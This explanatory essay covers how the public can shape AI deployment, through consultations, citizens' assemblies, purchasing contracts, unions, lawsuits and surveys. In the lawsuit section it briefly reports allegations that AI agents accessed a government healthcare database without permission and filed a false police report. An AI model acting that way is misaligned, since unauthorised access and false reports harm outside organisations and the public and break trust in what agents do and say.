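People can refuse to buy an AI product, as defenders of the market point out. This works fairly well for the revision timetables, at least when pupils can choose for themselves, but it does much less for people harmed by other people's use. Suppose a product does $6 million of harm a year to its customers and $24 million to everyone else. If a fifth of the customers leave and the harm falls in proportion, outsiders still lose $19.2 million a year, which they can't reduce by refusing the product because they never bought it.

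Many people can't refuse an AI system because they don't know it is being used on them. In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them and their rights. Its examples include systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. They also include cameras that recognise faces in public without consent, and people could avoid these only by staying away from the street.

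Customers can also punish caution. Jackson notes that some users responded to OpenAI's decision by promising to switch to Anthropic's models.

### Comments, panels, purchasers and unions

The cheapest way to involve the public is to publish an assessment and invite comments. The pharmacy chain could do this a month before it opened its medicines assistant to customers. A midwife might notice that the chain had tested no questions about breastfeeding, and the chain could fix that before anyone was hurt. Comments have more influence when the recipient must answer them. A company that asks for comments voluntarily can ignore them, but American federal agencies generally have to respond to significant comments on a proposed regulation, and a court may overturn the regulation if they don't.

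A panel of affected people can do more when the people at risk from a deployment can be identified. For the sepsis system, a hospital might bring together former patients, relatives of people who died, and nurses to help choose what the trial measures and which results should stop it. Survivors may care a great deal about lasting disability, which a count of deaths would miss. A panel of future fraud victims is harder to form, though past victims could speak for them.

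Hospitals, schools and other purchasers can set conditions in the contract, such as a pilot, published error rates and the right to leave without a penalty. Their main problem is weak bargaining power. The Joint Committee on Human Rights criticises developers' freedom to pass liability on to organisations that use their systems but are often less powerful and less able to prevent harm. A hospital that pays $200,000 a year to a company with $100 million in annual revenue provides 0.2% of that revenue, while 200 such hospitals negotiating together provide 40%. Hospitals should also ask their patients what to demand, because a hospital may care more about its own costs than about what patients need.

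Unions can win conditions that workers can enforce. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract stopped film and television studios from requiring writers to use AI. In 2025, after a strike of almost 11 months, American video game performers won rules on consent and disclosure for digital copies of their voices and bodies. But a union mainly protects people who already have jobs. If AI reduces hiring, the young people who never get a first job are not represented in the negotiations.

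### Three recent exercises

In the Snohomish assembly, 29 residents met over three weekends in May and June 2026 to advise the county on its own use of AI (Sanford, 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*). The organisers chose them at random, aimed for a group that matched the county's population, and paid each of them $500. The participants heard from experts in law, technology and government, drafted proposals in small groups and then voted. Each proposal needed 80% support, and 35 of more than 50 passed.

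The assembly wanted people to make all final decisions, residents to know when they were dealing with AI, and a board that included members of the public to oversee the use of AI. It also recommended introducing new uses in stages, starting with pilots, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. Some participants also changed their minds. One who had hoped to stop the county using AI came to understand why others wanted it, and a software engineer who had wanted the county to make the most of AI began to think more about fairness.

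The effect on policy is less certain. The county council recognised the assembly's work in July (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). Jared Mead, a council member, told Sanford that the council probably couldn't adopt every recommendation but that shelving them would be a disappointment. The 80% rule also favours proposals that few people oppose, because six members could block any proposal if all 29 voted. The group disagreed about whether the county should be able to replace employees with AI, and councils most need guidance on questions like that.

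*Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), based on an announcement from the governor's office, describes a much larger and looser effort, an online programme that opened to every California resident in May. Participants most strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. The state says that the results will guide its policy. But a supporter and an opponent of the sepsis system could both endorse all three priorities, so the priorities can't settle whether to deploy it. The announcement doesn't give the number of participants.

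A more traditional body, the AI task force that the Washington State legislature created in 2024, has had a clearer effect so far. The task force commissioned research that included a survey of workers' views. It made 11 policy recommendations, according to the state Attorney General's Office, and lawmakers introduced bills on eight of them. A bill may still fail, and the task force was not a random sample of the public. But lawmakers probably acted on its advice partly because the legislature had asked for it.

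### A citizens' assembly for the whole world

A county can't control how fast AI companies build stronger models. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of both AI companies and governments. It compares the race between AI developers to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each is tempted to leave and catch a hare.

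Suppose a company gains 10 if everyone slows down, 6 if it races ahead, and nothing if it slows down alone. If p is the chance that its rivals will slow down too, slowing down gains it 10p on average, so it should slow down when p is above 60%. The company therefore needs reassurance about its rivals more than punishment. Landemore and Tang argue that outside evaluators can't provide enough reassurance if the companies hire them and choose the risk thresholds, and they want a witness that all sides can believe.

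An assembly of randomly chosen citizens could help rivals trust each other to slow down, but only if the companies and governments prefer a shared slowdown to racing ahead. A company that valued racing more would race even if it completely trusted its rivals. It is also unclear why officials in Beijing or Washington would trust randomly chosen citizens more than their own inspectors. An assembly might be more useful for deciding how much risk is acceptable, with inspectors checking whether companies stay within that limit. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI is trying to make such assemblies part of international AI governance.

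### The lawsuit against new models

People who can't join a panel can sometimes go to court. In November 2026, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes AI agents that accessed an Australian government healthcare database without permission and submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. If these accounts are accurate, the affected organisations had not chosen to take part in any test.

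The nonprofits want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable AI systems, and to stop AI from autonomously conducting research into such systems (EconoTimes, *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, 2026). They accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026).

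The nonprofits rely on a California law that requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI. Someone who faces only a future risk would have trouble bringing the same case, even if that risk were very large.

A lawsuit by nonprofits against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could lead a court to weigh the benefits of more capable AI against its risks. One of their claims is that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, according to *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) on the news site Bot Mutiny, which had found no ruling by 13 November. To decide whether a nuisance is unreasonable, California courts compare the seriousness of the harm with the social value of the conduct. But a single order against all more capable systems would treat a better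 sepsis model and a better hacking tool alike.

A court could issue a narrower order. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny reports that after the filing, OpenAI paused training its most capable models and said it would wait for additional safeguards. The filing may have influenced OpenAI, but the company was also dealing with a series of incidents involving its agents.

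People who want faster progress can sue too. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes a case in which AI users accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down. A court can rule on either group's legal claims, but it can't determine which group has more public support.

### Which uses people think are worth the risk

Surveys suggest that people judge AI by what it is for. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 American adults. Half were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. About three-quarters wanted AI to play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, and about two-thirds wanted it to help develop medicines, but about three-quarters wanted it to play no role in advising people about their religious faith.

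In a British survey published in 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked people separately about the benefits of AI and their worries about it. Respondents were much more positive about using AI to detect cancer than about driverless cars, and 72 percent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

These results help in deciding where to look for worthwhile deployments, but they predate the incidents of 2026 and measure general attitudes rather than judgments about a particular system. Anyone surveying the public about the sepsis system should tell people that it is expected to save 340 patients and kill 40, then ask whether they would want their own hospital to use it.

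Averages can also hide the views of the people most at risk. Suppose 500 of a town's 10,000 residents would often be stopped because of errors by a facial recognition system. If 20% of them support the system, along with 72% of everyone else, a survey of the whole town would find 69% support. The town should report the two groups' answers separately. Even then, majority support doesn't settle whether the system is fair to the 500.

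### How participation goes wrong

Random selection does not guarantee a representative panel. The Snohomish organisers mailed about 15,000 invitations, and the participants came from the minority willing to give up three weekends. A small panel can also miss small groups. If 2% of residents depend on a particular disability service, a random panel of 29 has a 56% chance of including none of them. Organisers who expect a deployment to affect such a group should reserve places for its members.

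Consultation often starts after the main decision. Snohomish County was already using some AI tools, and the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* describes the assembly's task as considering how AI could make services more effective and efficient. One participant who had hoped to stop the county using AI concluded that this was not an option. Another complained to Sanford that the facilitators kept steering the group away from the environment. The organisers replied that they had to keep to the council's question. A narrow question helps a group finish its work, but whoever writes it can exclude the best option before anyone votes. Participants should therefore be able to add options and to recommend against deployment.

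Participants also depend on others for technical information. Mead admitted that most elected officials, himself included, have little idea how government is using AI. If the only expert available works for the seller, participants may never hear about tests that went badly. They need access to the test results, a budget for their own advisers, and time to question experts who disagree. Evaluation of the process should be independent too. In Snohomish, one organisation was due to advise on the assembly's design and then evaluate the assembly, so it would partly be assessing its own work.

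### Questions to ask about any deployment

A citizen or journalist can learn a good deal without any technical training by asking whoever is responsible:

1. What would people use or do if you didn't deploy this, and how much better is it than that?
2. Who measured the benefit, on which people, and who paid for the study?
3. Who could be harmed without ever using it, and what did they say when you asked them?
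4. Which other options did you consider, and why did you reject them?
5. What result would make you restrict or withdraw it, and who has the power to do so?
6. What could the public still change, and have you already signed a contract or announced a launch date?
7. Which independent experts have seen the full evidence, and where do they disagree with you?
8. How will people find out that AI affected them, and who will compensate them if it does harm?
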